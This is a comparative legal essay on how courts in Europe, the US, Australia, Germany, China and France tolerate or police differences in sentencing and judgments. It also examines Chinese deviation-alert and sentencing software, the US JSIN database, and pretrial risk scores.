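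*Macatė v. Lithuania* (2023), a later case about a children's book, shows that a state can weigh a legitimate aim differently from its neighbors but can't use the margin to decide which aims are legitimate. The book was a collection of fairy tales, two of which included same-sex couples. Its publisher suspended distribution, then resumed it with a label warning that the book might harm children under 14. Lithuania said it was protecting children, much as Britain had in 1976. The court's Grand Chamber, a panel of 17 judges that hears its most important cases, found that the real purpose of the restrictions was to keep children from seeing same-sex relationships presented as equivalent to others, and held that this was not a legitimate aim.

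American obscenity law gives a similar freedom to much smaller communities. A California jury convicted Marvin Miller for mailing unsolicited brochures for sexually explicit books, after the judge told it to apply the state's standards. In *Miller v. California* (1973), the US Supreme Court approved the use of a local standard. The majority reasoned that people in Maine or Mississippi should not have to accept what is tolerated in Las Vegas or New York. Under the Court's three-part test, a work is obscene if the average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that as a whole it appeals to a "prurient", or unhealthy, interest in sex. It must also depict, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct defined by state law, and it must lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

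Local standards govern the first part of the test and the question of what is patently offensive, but the Supreme Court said in *Pope v. Illinois* (1987) that a jury must judge serious value as a reasonable person would, whatever the local majority thinks. Judges also limit what juries can find patently offensive. A Georgia jury convicted a cinema manager for showing *Carnal Knowledge*, a mainstream Hollywood film, and the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the verdict in 1974 because nothing in the film could count as patently offensive.

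The weak point is the evidence for a community's standard. Prosecutors need not prove the standard, since jurors may rely on their own sense of the place where they live. Two juries in the same town can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same magazine, and nobody can say which was mistaken. That looks more like disagreement between individual jurors than a local policy. The doctrine also assumes that sellers can choose which communities to sell in. A website reaches all of them, so its owner may have to satisfy the strictest. The justices were divided over this problem when it came before them in 2002.

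### Guidelines that judges may reject

US federal law requires judges to consider the need to avoid "unwarranted sentence disparities" among defendants with similar records who have committed similar crimes. The word "unwarranted" implies that some disparities are warranted, but the statute doesn't list them. For almost two decades, binding sentencing guidelines largely determined which disparities were warranted, because a judge usually needed a reason allowed by the guidelines to impose a sentence outside their range.

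*United States v. Booker* (2005) made the mandatory federal sentencing guidelines advisory, for a reason that had little to do with disparity. A jury had convicted Freddie Booker of a crack cocaine offence on evidence that he had 92.5 grams, which gave a guideline range of 210 to 262 months. At sentencing, the judge found it more likely than not that he had dealt another 566 grams and had obstructed justice. Those findings raised the range to between 360 months and life, and the judge sentenced him to 360 months. The Supreme Court held that this violated his right to a jury, because facts that the jury never found had raised the longest sentence the judge could lawfully impose. Judges must still calculate the range and consider it, but they can now choose another sentence if they explain why, and appeal courts review the result for reasonableness.

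*Booker* left open whether a judge could reject a guideline solely because the judge considered it bad policy. At the time, the guidelines treated one gram of crack as equal to 100 grams of powder cocaine. Derrick Kimbrough's sentencing range, which included a fixed term for a gun, was 228 to 270 months. For powder, it would have been 97 to 106. The judge thought the ratio unjust and sentenced him to 180 months. The government objected that if judges each applied their own ratio, they would create the disparities that Congress wanted to avoid. In *Kimbrough v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court upheld the sentence and accepted that advisory guidelines would make sentences somewhat less uniform. It also noted that the Sentencing Commission itself had criticized the ratio, and suggested that appeal courts might look more closely when a judge rejects a guideline that the commission based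 on its own research.

Two years later, in *Spears v. United States*, the court confirmed that a judge could replace the ratio in ordinary cases, not just for unusual defendants. The judge in that case had used 20 to 1. From then on, two judges in the same courthouse could lawfully apply different ratios to identical defendants. This is hard to reconcile with the condition of even application. The best defense is that the old ratio was so hard to justify that applying it uniformly would have been worse. Congress seems to have partly agreed, since in 2010 it cut the ratio to about 18 to 1.

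Fast-track programs created another lawful difference, between districts. Federal prosecutors near the Mexican border had so many immigration cases that they offered shorter sentences to defendants who pleaded guilty quickly and gave up certain rights, such as the right to most appeals. In 2003 Congress authorized reductions of up to four offence levels in districts where the attorney general had approved a program. For a man with a moderate criminal record who had returned to the country after deportation, a four-level reduction could lower the sentencing range from 46–57 months to 30–37 months. A defendant with the same record and offence who pleaded guilty just as quickly in a district without a program could not get the reduction.

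The Sentencing Commission warned Congress that this geographical difference was hard to reconcile with the aim of reducing unwarranted disparity. Several appeal courts reasoned, in effect, that Congress could not have thought a disparity unwarranted when it had authorized the programs that caused it. Others held after *Kimbrough* that judges in districts without a program could give lower sentences to offset the difference. The Justice Department removed much of the difference in 2012 by telling every district that prosecuted illegal re-entry to offer a program.

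Congress clearly had the authority to create the discount for quick pleas. A heavy caseload is a legitimate reason to offer one, but it is unrelated to what the defendant did or deserves. If authorization alone made a disparity warranted, defendants would be protected from "unwarranted" disparities only when judges or prosecutors exceeded their powers, never when the legislature created the disparity.

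### Principles instead of numbers in Australia

Australian judges reject the idea that consistency is numerical. The leading statement is the High Court of Australia's *Hili v The Queen* (2010), an appeal by two men who had each evaded more than A$360,000 in tax. The first judge sentenced each to 18 months, with release after seven months. Prosecutors appealed, and a New South Wales court doubled both sentences to three years, with release after 18 months. It said that federal offenders normally spend between 60 and 66% of their sentences in prison.

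The High Court held that no such norm existed or should exist. The statute requires a sentence "of a severity appropriate in all the circumstances of the offence", and a judge who starts with a percentage and then looks for special circumstances works in the wrong order. Even the court that announced the norm had not followed it, since 18 months is half of three years. But the High Court left the longer sentences in place because the original ones were plainly too low for planned fraud over several years.

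Under the joint judgment, courts should seek consistency in applying the relevant legal principles. This doesn't require numerically equal sentences, and equal sentences don't prove that the principles were applied consistently. Tables and graphs of past sentences are "not useful" to a sentencing judge, according to the judgment, because they give the lengths of sentences without the reasons. Judges can use past sentences as a yardstick, but the range of those sentences isn't necessarily correct and doesn't bind later judges. An appeal court can't intervene just because a sentence is markedly different from others. It has to conclude that the judge must have misapplied some principle, even if it can't identify the exact mistake.

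A deviation alert measures how far a decision differs from others, and on this view difference alone doesn't justify intervention. The High Court of Australia still compared cases, giving weight to two other tax frauds of similar size. One offender, who had evaded about A$318,000, got two and a half years. The other, a tax agent whose frauds involved just under A$329,000, got six years. These sentences are far apart, but the court knew something about each offender. The first was a public figure who had acted from need and had endured two years of public contempt. The original sentences for Hili and Jones were well below both. The comparison helped because the judges could read the reasons for the sentences as well as the figures.

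The court also rejected statistics because Australia sentences very few federal offenders each year, and their cases vary too much for useful analysis. That argument is weaker for common crimes in a large country. According to Xinhua, Chinese courts heard 222,078 theft cases at first instance in 2012, enough to reveal patterns that no judge could notice from reading judgments. The objection that sentence lengths don't reveal the reasons behind them applies however many cases there are.

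The Australian rule has a drawback too. Two judges can apply the same principles, explain themselves well and still give sentences that differ by a year, and an appeal court may find no error in either. *Hili* acknowledges the danger by quoting an earlier chief justice, Murray Gleeson, who said that outcomes should depend "as little as possible" on which judge hears the case. But if nobody may look at sentencing statistics, nobody will know how much the choice of judge affects the outcome. The rule is best read as allowing appeal courts to use statistics to decide which sentences to examine, while requiring them to find any error in the judge's reasons.

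In Australia, too, the relevant law and past cases depend on whether a crime is federal or state. State courts try many federal crimes and might be tempted to follow their own state's habits. In *The Queen v Pham* (2015), the High Court of Australia set aside orders that Victoria's Court of Appeal had made in a federal drug case. Three of the judges, quoted in the Judicial Commission of New South Wales' *Special Bulletin 9* (2015), said that preferring one state's sentencing practices was "contrary to principle" and tended to make inconsistency worse. A state court looks to past cases from the whole country for a federal crime, but starts from its own state's law for a state crime.

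### One code and many local habits in Germany

Germany has a single criminal code, but its 16 states run nearly all the criminal courts and prosecution offices. The code bases the sentence on the offender's guilt. The Federal Court of Justice has long held that guilt determines a range of acceptable sentences rather than a single point, and that the trial judge chooses within the range. A defender of right answers might say something similar about six to nine months for Bob.

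Local sentencing habits have developed within those ranges. Volker Grundies, a criminologist at the Max Planck Institute in Freiburg, compared court districts after adjusting for the offence and the offender's record. He found that courts in Upper Bavaria and southern Hesse tended to be harsher than average, while those in Baden and Schleswig-Holstein were more lenient. No legislature chose this pattern, which probably comes partly from judges learning the usual sentence from their colleagues. This makes each court more consistent internally but allows differences between courts to grow. In 2018 Germany's national congress of jurists debated whether the country needed sentencing guidelines.

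In 1994 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld the criminal ban on cannabis, partly because prosecutors could drop minor cases of possession for personal use. It told the states to ensure that their prosecutors did so in an essentially uniform way, but the states kept setting different limits. Before Germany partly legalized cannabis in 2024, many states allowed prosecutors to drop cases involving up to 6 grams, while Berlin's limit was 10 grams and could be extended to 15. Under the same federal statute, someone caught with 8 grams could expect to go free in Berlin but might well face charges in Munich.

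Germany's constitutional court accepted that the states would enforce the law separately, but required them to be "essentially uniform" in deciding who deserved punishment. It gave no numerical threshold for uniformity, and the differences between states lasted for decades. Enforcing such a limit requires someone to measure the differences and someone with the power to correct them. German researchers measured them, but no institution reliably corrected them.

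German law is stricter about sentences meant to deter others. A judge may raise a sentence for this purpose only after finding that similar offences have become dangerously more common, and the sentence must stay within the range that the offender's guilt allows. A judge's impression that restaurant thefts are rising would not be enough.

### China's provincial thresholds

China allows regional variation in its theft law. The 2013 interpretation gives a range for each of three thresholds. Each province's high court and procuratorate (prosecuting body) choose local figures within those ranges, based on economic development and with regard to public order. The two national bodies that issued the interpretation must approve the figures. Xinhua reported only the lowest permitted figures. *量刑指导意见的司法实践与重构* (Peng, 2021), a study of how China's sentencing guidance works in theft cases, gives the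 figures for Guangzhou, which are the highest permitted.

| Amount stolen | Usual prison range | Lowest permitted threshold | Threshold in Guangzhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Relatively large" | Up to 3 years | 1,000 yuan | 3,000 yuan |
| "Huge" | 3 to 10 years | 30,000 yuan | 100,000 yuan |
| "Especially huge" | 10 years to life | 300,000 yuan | 500,000 yuan |

Suppose one thief steals 50,000 yuan in Guangzhou and another steals the same amount in a province that uses the lowest thresholds. In Guangzhou the amount counts as "relatively large". Peng reports that sentences there typically start at six months for a theft of 3,000 yuan, and that each further 15,000 yuan can add three to six months. The remaining 47,000 yuan would add 9 to 19 months, for a total of roughly 15 to 25 months. In the other province the amount counts as "huge", and the starting point under the guidance is three to four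 years. Before any reductions, such as for a confession, the two sentences would differ by at least 11 months, even though both judges had followed the law exactly.

A national comparison tool that matched cases by the amount stolen would treat this gap as inconsistency. Suppose it finds 15 similar thefts from provinces with low thresholds, with sentences of about 40 months, and 5 from Guangzhou, with sentences of about 20. The median is about 40 months, so a Guangzhou judge who drafts an ordinary, lawful 20-month sentence gets an alert. If the judge follows the alert and imposes 40 months, the sentence will unlawfully exceed the three-year maximum that normally applies to such a theft in Guangzhou.

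Differences of this kind may have contributed to the inconsistency that Wang and colleagues measured among seven Chinese regions. They explain little about Alice and Bob, because a theft of 4,000 yuan falls in the lowest prison range everywhere.

A better tool could measure each theft against the local threshold. The 50,000 yuan stolen in Guangzhou is half the "huge" threshold there, so it would be equivalent to a theft of 15,000 in the other province. But no single conversion rate works, because Guangzhou's three thresholds are 3, 3.3 and 1.7 times the lowest permitted ones. The designer would also need to know the date of each theft, to apply the threshold in force that day, and where in the province it happened, because Guangdong's high court sorts areas into classes. Xinhua reports that the lowest of the three thresholds can also fall by half in certain cases, such as thefts by people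 with earlier theft convictions.

Even a tool that handled all this would miss the cases that never reached a court. A theft of 2,000 yuan can lead to prison where the threshold is 1,000, while in Guangzhou it is usually not a crime unless another factor, such as pickpocketing, makes it one. Three thefts within two years are normally enough for a conviction whatever the amount. But in a January 2026 guiding case about a man suspected of multiple thefts, the Supreme People's Procuratorate (2026) said that prosecutors should refuse to approve an arrest when the circumstances as a whole are significantly minor and the harm minimal, because the conduct is then not a crime. Prosecutors in different cities will apply that standard differently, and a database of judgments would contain only the cases that went to court. Du Bois-Pedain points out more generally that regional prosecution policies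 affect which cases reach the courts, so cases with the same label may not be equally serious.

Thresholds are a fairly crude way to allow for local conditions, since they follow administrative borders rather than the victim's means. Their advantage is that anyone can look them up, and judges in the same area have to use the same figure. Peng compared sentences in Guangzhou's richer and poorer districts, which share the same thresholds, to test whether judges also made private adjustments for local wealth. In 852 cases, with other facts held constant, the difference was not statistically significant.

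Recorded legal factors explained about 54% of the variation in prison terms but only 35% in fines. Judges told Peng that a defendant's ability to pay mattered more in setting fines than anything except the amount stolen. National guidance did not formally recognize that factor until 2021, so before then judges had no clear authority in the guidance to consider it, even though it was relevant. Some of the unexplained variation in fines may have been sensible allowance for poverty, but someone reading only the judgments would have had trouble telling it from noise.

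### What the doctrines share and where they conflict

| Doctrine | Who may vary | On what matter | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of appreciation | Each state's legislature and courts | How to pursue aims such as protecting morals | Legitimate aim, proportionate means, European review |
| Community standards | Local juries | What is prurient or patently offensive | State definitions and a non-local test of serious value |
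| US advisory guidelines | Individual judges | The sentence, including disagreement with guideline policy | Statute, stated reasons and review for reasonableness |
| Fast-track programs | Prosecutors in approved districts | Discounts for early guilty pleas | Four offence levels |
| *Hili* | Individual judges | The weight of facts in a particular case | Correct principles, enforced on appeal |
| German sentencing law | Trial judges | The sentence within the range set by guilt | The code and appellate review |
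| Chinese theft thresholds | Provincial high courts and procuratorates | Amounts that trigger each prison range | National ranges and central approval |

All seven give a particular decision-maker the power to vary, within limits. None treats a difference in results as proof of wrongdoing. A complaint succeeds only if the decision-maker had the wrong aim, misapplied a principle or exceeded a fixed limit, and another institution usually has to make that finding.

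Legal systems disagree about whether place is a good reason for a difference. A Chinese province may set its own thresholds for theft, and obscenity standards may differ between American towns, but an Australian court may not favor its own state's sentencing practices for a federal crime. The difference depends on whether the national authorities delegated the choice, not on whether there is one national statute, since the Chinese thresholds and the Australian rule both operate under national criminal law.

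These systems differ most sharply over individual judges who have their own policies. Suppose a judge adds three months to a sentence like Bob's because restaurant thefts seem to be spreading. An American federal judge could probably defend the addition by explaining it. A German judge would first have to establish a dangerous increase in such thefts. An Australian appeal court would focus much more on the principle behind the extra time than on its length.

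In China, the judge might not need to defend the policy. The guidance lets judges choose any starting point up to a year for a theft just over the lowest threshold. Peng found that judges often decide on a final sentence by feel and then adjust the starting point until the calculation produces it. Bob's judge could have raised the starting point from six months to nine within the guidance, without mentioning restaurants.

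## What happened when courts began checking judgments against similar cases?

Written guidance can't guarantee consistency if judges work backward from the sentence they want. China has also tried comparing judgments. Du explains that the Supreme People's Court promoted "similar judgments for similar cases" during the reforms of 2014 to 2017 as a way of supervising trials. Comparisons can help judges learn how colleagues handle a problem, but superiors can also use them to identify judges whose decisions differ from their colleagues'.

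### What the national rules require

The 2020 rules require judges to search for similar cases when the law is unclear. According to the Library of Congress, judges must also search when they propose to send a case to a meeting of specialized judges or to the adjudication committee, the senior decision-making body within a court, or when a court president or division head tells them to. Judges would usually not need to search in an ordinary phone theft case.

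The judge in charge of the case is responsible for the accuracy of the search, but someone else may do it. Yuan (2022), in *How "Case Law" Works in the Chinese Courts*, recalls often doing these searches as an intern in courts in three cities. The judge's assistant usually reviewed the results before passing them on.

The results go into the case file, often as part of a trial report. According to the Supreme People's Court Monitor, the parties and their lawyers cannot see this report. The parties can also submit similar cases. If they submit one of the Supreme People's Court's guiding cases, the court must state in its judgment whether it referred to that case and why. With any other case, the judge may respond in the judgment or just discuss it with the parties, so a thief whose lawyer found ten lighter sentences for similar thefts might get only a spoken answer.

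In February 2024 China's Supreme People's Court opened the People's Court Case Database, a collection of selected cases. Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Launches Database to Help Judges Make More Uniform Decisions* (2024) reported concerns that it signaled the end of an older public archive of judgments. Rules issued that May, translated by Wininger (2024) in *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Working Procedures for the Construction and Operation*, state that courts "shall search" the database when hearing a case. Courts must decide with reference to similar cases in it, but can't use those cases as the legal basis for a judgment. Finder (2024), in *Update on the People's Court Case Database*, reads the duty to search more narrowly, as applying when a judge is already carrying out a similar-case search. On that reading, a judge hearing a routine theft case usually doesn't have to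 search the database, though Wininger's translation would require it.

The database held 4,338 edited cases in December 2024. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) reports that the older archive holds more than 160 million documents. The 2024 rules generally allow no more than two reference cases on the same specific legal issue. Two cases can show a judge how to apply a rule, but not how widely sentences vary. The database is therefore better suited to promoting consistency of approach than of outcome.

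Finder asked a small, informal sample of experienced judges about the database. They found it helpful, but several said it had too few cases in any one area to allow a real comparison, and one complained that the summaries left out too many facts. The rules also count use of the database in judges' evaluations, so a judge who ignores it may be penalized even though most of its cases aren't binding.

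### Who sees a deviation alert

Judges who must search for similar cases make the comparison themselves, while a deviation alert system makes it automatically. The best-known national example is Faxin 2.0, a platform that the Supreme People's Court backed and launched in 2020.

*Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026) describes how Faxin checks draft judgments. Faxin shows the judge similar cases and their usual range of results. If the draft departs materially from that range, Faxin warns the judge, records the warning under the judge's account and may refer the draft to a supervisor. In a civil case, for example, an unusually high award of damages could go to a superior for review before the judgment is issued. The parties would see the final judgment and its ordinary reasons, but not the warning or the suggested range.

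Lim and Akdemir base their account of the warnings and records on a white paper that the Supreme People's Court published in 2019, before the launch, so it is better evidence of the system's design than of daily practice. Ferrari and colleagues go further and report an alert whenever a decision differs from the software's recommendation, but they cite Lim and Akdemir, so their report isn't independent confirmation. Lim and Akdemir also warn that judges may comply only on the surface, matching their drafts to the system while using their discretion in other ways.

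Drawing on fieldwork, Luo reports in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026) that judges must justify deviations to court leaders before they can proceed, and that some platforms suggest corrections automatically. Internal court authorities, rather than the law, often decide what counts as a similar case. In one court in Jiangsu province, judges described software that drafts whole judgments as "multiple-choice justice" with little room for their own views. Luo also finds that judges start from the recommended outcome and then look for precedents to support it, which would make their written reasons a poor guide to how they decided.

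Luo's account is the most direct evidence of pressure on judges, but Luo doesn't say how many courts work this way. Practice varies, and Jamestown Foundation's *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems* concludes that no typical "smart court" exists. Official reports describe supervision platforms in Jiangxi province and the city of Yibin, but Papagianneas (2023), in *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice*, cautions that such reports show how the judiciary wants automation to work, not how officials use it.

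Requiring judges to explain unusual decisions isn't objectionable in itself. Hessick and Markel both wanted judges to give reasons and higher courts to review them. Under the practice Luo describes, however, judges must give this extra explanation only when they depart from the usual result, and they give it to a superior who hasn't heard the parties.

Suppose Bob's judge drafts a sentence of six months for the stolen phone, the software flags it because nine is normal, and the division head persuades the judge to impose nine. Bob can appeal the nine-month sentence, but he won't know that the judge first chose six, or why the judge changed it.

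### The Shanghai prosecution data

Shanghai's System 206 finds similar criminal cases and recommends sentences. Police, prosecutors, courts and the technology company iFlytek began developing it in 2017. It uses more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven the suspect.

*When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026) compared cases that prosecutors handled with and without the system. Cases handled with it took 23% less time. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with its help and 65.6% of those made without it.

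The 10-point difference could mean that the recommendations improved. A prosecutor who has just seen 20 similar cases should find it easier to propose a sentence that the court considers normal. That would be a gain in consistency and might also explain some of the time saved. But it would show only that prosecutors had become better at predicting what judges do, including any mistakes judges regularly make.

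Prosecutors may also have used the system in easier cases, which could make the software look effective even if it had no effect. Suppose judges accept 80% of recommendations in simple cases and 50% in complex ones, whether or not the prosecutor used the software. If 86% of the AI-assisted cases are simple, compared with 52% of the others, the acceptance rates will be 75.8% and 65.6%, as in Shanghai. If simple cases take 10 days and complex ones take 20, with or without the software, the AI-assisted cases will average 11.4 days and the others 14.8, a difference of 23%.

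I chose those numbers to match the results, and the real groups may have been much more alike. But Ferrari and colleagues, citing the full study by Wu and Lin, report that use of System 206 was concentrated in simple, high-volume cases. Guilty pleas could add to the effect. Under Chinese law since 2018, courts should generally accept prosecutors' recommendations when defendants admit guilt and accept punishment. If prosecutors used the system more often in such cases, acceptance would be higher for that reason alone.

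A third possibility is that judges defer to the software. They may trust a recommendation more because software supports it, or they may have seen a similar figure themselves, since System 206 assists both judges and prosecutors. If both consult the same system, their agreement is weaker evidence that the sentence is right than if each had reached it separately.

A trial that randomly assigned which cases prosecutors handled with the system would test whether easier cases explain the difference. Hiding the software's figures from judges would help test whether judges defer to them. Without such a trial, the data are consistent with the tool being useful but don't show how much it helped.

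### Anchoring on the first number

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first number a person sees. In their fieldwork, Wu and Lin found that prosecutors who saw the system's recommendation first had great difficulty departing from it, even when the facts might have justified a different sentence. This finding is about prosecutors, not judges, but a prosecutor's figure can anchor the judge.

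Experiments make the finding plausible. Lim and Akdemir cite *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences*, a 2006 study in which irrelevant numbers, including the result of a dice roll, influenced legal professionals' sentencing decisions. A recommendation from System 206 is more informative than a dice roll because it reflects what courts have done in other cases, so moving toward it may correct a careless first impression. Moving toward it is riskiest when the case differs from those others in a way the software has missed.

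A prosecutor might have proposed 8 months for a thief because of unusual family circumstances but, after seeing 12 months on the screen, come down only to 10. If the judge accepted, the statistics would record a successful recommendation, even though the sentence was two months longer because the prosecutor saw the 12-month figure first.

The sentence may then enter the data that the software uses for later cases. Suppose sentences for a crime have a standard deviation of 4 months, and a tool flags any that are more than two standard deviations, or 8 months, from the average. If every judge moves a quarter of the way toward the average, the standard deviation falls to 3 months. When the designers update the tool with the new sentences, its limit falls to 6 months. A judge who still gives 7 months more than the average, for the same good reason as before, now gets an alert.

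Anchoring can affect defendants too. Wu and Lin say that prosecutors may show a defendant the system's prediction, such as three to five years in prison, and offer to recommend the lower end in return for a guilty plea. Defense lawyers have no access to the system and often don't know that prosecutors are using it. They can't check whether the supposedly similar cases involved people like their client.

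### Why Chinese courts wanted closer checks

China had serious problems for these tools to address. Wang and colleagues' results for traffic offences point to differences between regions. Ferrari and colleagues report that cases have increased about 30-fold since 1978 while the number of judges has only tripled, so each judge has roughly ten times as many cases. Some county courts also have far fewer resources than big-city courts. Judicature International's *How Technology is Changing Justice in China* summarizes research by Zhiyu Li and Benjamin Chen, who found that technology was helping courts with their backlogs and giving litigants cheaper ways to settle disputes.

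Judges also faced improper pressure. Papagianneas writes that the courts were long vulnerable to local political and business interests, which led to many corruption scandals. Litigants could sometimes change a ruling by threatening to protest. Papagianneas and Junius (2023) write in *Fairness and justice through automation in China's smart courts* that the courts faced a serious credibility crisis by 2012.

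A record of similar cases could protect an honest judge. If a local official wants a light sentence for a friend convicted of theft, the judge can point out that other thieves got two years and that a lighter sentence would attract attention. This is probably the best argument for alerts that supervisors can see, since a private warning would do little to stop a corrupt judge.

These checks work less well when the pressure comes from above. Court leaders are party members with political responsibilities, and Papagianneas argues that supervision gives the party-state a way to intervene in cases when its interests are at stake. An alert that makes it harder for a county official to interfere in a case may also help a senior official find cases to interfere in. Whether defendants benefit depends partly on whether local or senior interference was worse to begin with.

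### The dispute over judges' discretion

In *Automating Fairness?*, Stern, Liebman and colleagues (2021) warn that the data behind Chinese court software are incomplete and the algorithms are often untested. Missing judgments are a particular problem when judges search for similar cases. If a court publishes routine convictions but withholds controversial acquittals, a judge who searches its judgments will get a false impression of what colleagues decide.

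Stern and colleagues also fear that such software will weaken judges' authority and create new blind spots for the state. Comparing judgments can reveal a problem only if some judges respond to it differently. Suppose judges notice that a new kind of loan fraud ruins its victims. If alerts discourage all of them from departing from the usual sentence, the database will show consistent sentencing, and the central authorities may not learn that anything has changed.

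Papagianneas and Junius object that critics treat reduced discretion as an unwanted side effect when it may be what reformers intend. They describe an official ideology in which only the Communist Party knows the common good, so legitimate conflicts of values cannot arise. Regional variation can still exist, as in China's theft thresholds, but only because the national authorities have approved it.

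This explains why officials might welcome a result that Stern and colleagues fear, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to welcome it. A defendant whose unusual circumstances went unheard has the same complaint whether or not the designers foresaw that outcome.

In *Towards Smarter and Fairer Justice?*, Papagianneas (2021) reviewed 55 Chinese articles from a search that ended in November 2019. Most of the scholars expected technology to make procedures and results more consistent, but they disagreed about whether that was desirable. Wu (2018), a legal scholar, wanted to use automation to restrict judges' discretion. Qian, writing the same year, replied in effect that this would turn the courts into just another law enforcement agency and weaken their role in interpreting the law. Others argued that software can't balance consistency against the particular circumstances of a case.

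They also disagreed about responsibility. Gao thought that a complete digital record would make it harder for judges to avoid blame, because anyone reviewing a case could see who had decided what. Ji thought judges could still avoid it by deferring to the algorithm. Wu and Lin's later fieldwork in Shanghai gives Ji some support, since they found that the system gave officials an excuse when a sentence turned out to be wrong. Only six of the 55 articles drew on a case study, a survey or visits to courts, so much of this debate was about what the software might do.

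### Shenzhen's expansion and the limits set in 2026

The software has spread since then. *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) reports that dozens more Chinese cities will adopt a system that Shenzhen's intermediate court built in 2024. The system uses large language models and covers 85 procedures, from filing a case to preparing documents.

The court's figures show that each judge handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than the year before. This 50% increase in workload doesn't show how long each case took or how much of the change came from AI. More filings, fewer judges or longer working hours could also have raised the average. The figures don't measure whether the judgments became more consistent.

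A judge with 744 cases a year has little time to disagree with software. Over 250 eight-hour working days, that caseload leaves about two hours and 40 minutes per case. If a court with this workload required judges to spend half an hour explaining each departure in writing, the explanation would take nearly a fifth of that time. Even a judge with no fear of superiors might decide that a small correction to the usual sentence wasn't worth the time.

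The Supreme People's Court has tried to set limits on AI. In the court's work report of 9 March 2026, its president, Zhang Jun, said that AI must keep an "assistive" role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin Global's *Two Sessions* (2026). He also called for developing such systems steadily and prudently.

These limits clearly rule out leaving a judgment to software. They don't obviously rule out deviation alerts, since a judge who gets one still signs the judgment. Personal responsibility may even make conformity more attractive. A judge who follows the usual range and turns out to be wrong can say that most colleagues would have done the same, a defense that isn't available after ignoring a recorded warning.

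### Designs that leave the judge alone

Courts elsewhere have compared decisions without giving supervisors a list of judges who departed from the norm. The table sets those designs beside China's.

| Design | Effect on the judge | Who sees the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| China's 2020 search rules | Inform, through a compulsory search in some cases | The judge and the court, but not usually the parties |
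| Chinese deviation alerts | Warn, and can discipline through supervisors and evaluations | The judge and supervisors |
| Scotland's Sentencing Information System | Informs | Judges |
| US Judiciary Sentencing Information (JSIN) | Informs | Anyone |
| French Cour de cassation's work on divergent rulings | Informs the court about conflicts in the law | The court's staff and judges |
| France's ban on profiling judges | Shields judges from outside comparison by name | Nobody may build such a comparison |

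Researchers at the University of Strathclyde began developing the Scottish system with senior judges in the 1990s, for use in the High Court, which tries Scotland's most serious crimes. A judge could enter a few facts about the offence and the offender, see the range of past sentences, and widen or narrow the search. Judges could choose whether to use it, and they did not have to explain a sentence outside the range.

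The system left judges free to decide which cases were similar, so it protected justified differences well. It did much less to prevent arbitrary ones, because a judge with unusual habits could choose not to consult it. A voluntary tool needs judges who want to know how their sentences compare, and those who most need the information may be the least interested in it. The system later fell into disuse.

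The US Sentencing Commission launched JSIN in 2021. A user enters the guideline for the crime, the offense level and the defendant's criminal history category. JSIN then shows the sentences given over the previous five years to federal defendants who matched on all three, leaving out those who got a reduction for helping prosecutors. Because the database is public, a defense lawyer can check the same figures as the judge, which isn't possible with System 206.

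JSIN can still set a misleading anchor. Its average and median prison terms cover only defendants who went to prison. Suppose six of ten similar defendants got 20 months and the other four got probation. JSIN would show an average of 20 months, but the average for the whole group is 12 if probation counts as zero. JSIN reports the share who went to prison separately, so readers can work this out, but those in a hurry may remember only the 20-month figure.

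France's Cour de cassation, the country's highest court for civil and criminal cases, has a different reason to compare rulings, because one of its main tasks is to keep the interpretation of the law uniform. It has worked with researchers at Inria, the national computer science institute, on software that finds similar rulings, as a first step toward detecting those that apply the same law differently. Legal experts must then decide whether two rulings really conflict.

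If they do, the court can settle the question in a later case. Neither judge need have made a mistake, since the law may have been unclear. China has a similar procedure. Under the 2020 rules, conflicting applications of the law found in a search go to a separate mechanism for resolving them. A conflict over what "carried" means in the pickpocketing rule suits this treatment much better than a three-month difference between two sentences, because a court can settle the meaning of a word with a general rule.

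France has also restricted the use of published judgments. A March 2019 law forbids anyone to reuse the identity data of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyze, compare or predict their professional practices. Violations are punishable by up to five years in prison. The Constitutional Council upheld the ban, which aims to protect judges from pressure and stop litigants from using profiles of judges to choose a favorable court.

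The ban protects judges who have good reasons for unusual decisions as well as those who are prejudiced. It allows comparisons of courts or legal arguments but makes research on individual judges legally risky. A study like Zambrano's, which modeled French appeal judges one at a time, could come close to violating it even without naming anyone. In the United States, TRAC can publish comparisons of federal judges' sentences. An American judge who ignores JSIN gets no official warning but may still have to answer reporters' questions.

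## Did risk scores make sentencing and bail more uniform?

A deviation alert compares a judge's draft with what other judges have done. American courts have relied more on risk scores, which are statistical estimates of the chance that a defendant will reoffend or miss court. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) describe the hope that these tools would standardize bail and sentencing decisions and that only the riskiest offenders would be locked up.

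### From a record to a recommendation

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) explains how Kentucky's courts scored defendants between 2011 and 2013. After an arrest, an officer answered a list of yes-or-no questions, mostly about the defendant's past, such as whether they had missed court before. The answers added points, and a total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The officer then phoned a judge, who heard the risk level but not the points and set bail within a few minutes. The judge therefore heard the same risk level for a defendant with 13 points as for one with 6, and a higher level for one with 14.

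Two officers in different parts of the state who gave the same answers would get the same score, so the tool does standardize a prediction. The prediction is not very accurate. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research, reports that six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common measure of accuracy. The measure is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a defendant who will offend than to one who won't, so a coin toss would score 0.5. Researchers also usually count arrests or convictions as reoffending, and these depend partly on how heavily the police patrol an area.

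Turning a score into advice requires a cut-off, and statistics can't determine where to set it. Suppose a tool sorts 1,000 defendants into a low-risk group of 600, of whom 10% would offend if released, a moderate group of 300 (20%) and a high group of 100 (40%). Jailing only the high group stops 40 people who would have offended and locks up 60 who would not. Jailing the moderate group as well stops another 60 but locks up another 240 who would not have offended. Two people who trust the same score can disagree about whether to jail four people who would not offend in order to stop one who would, because they may weigh liberty and safety differently.

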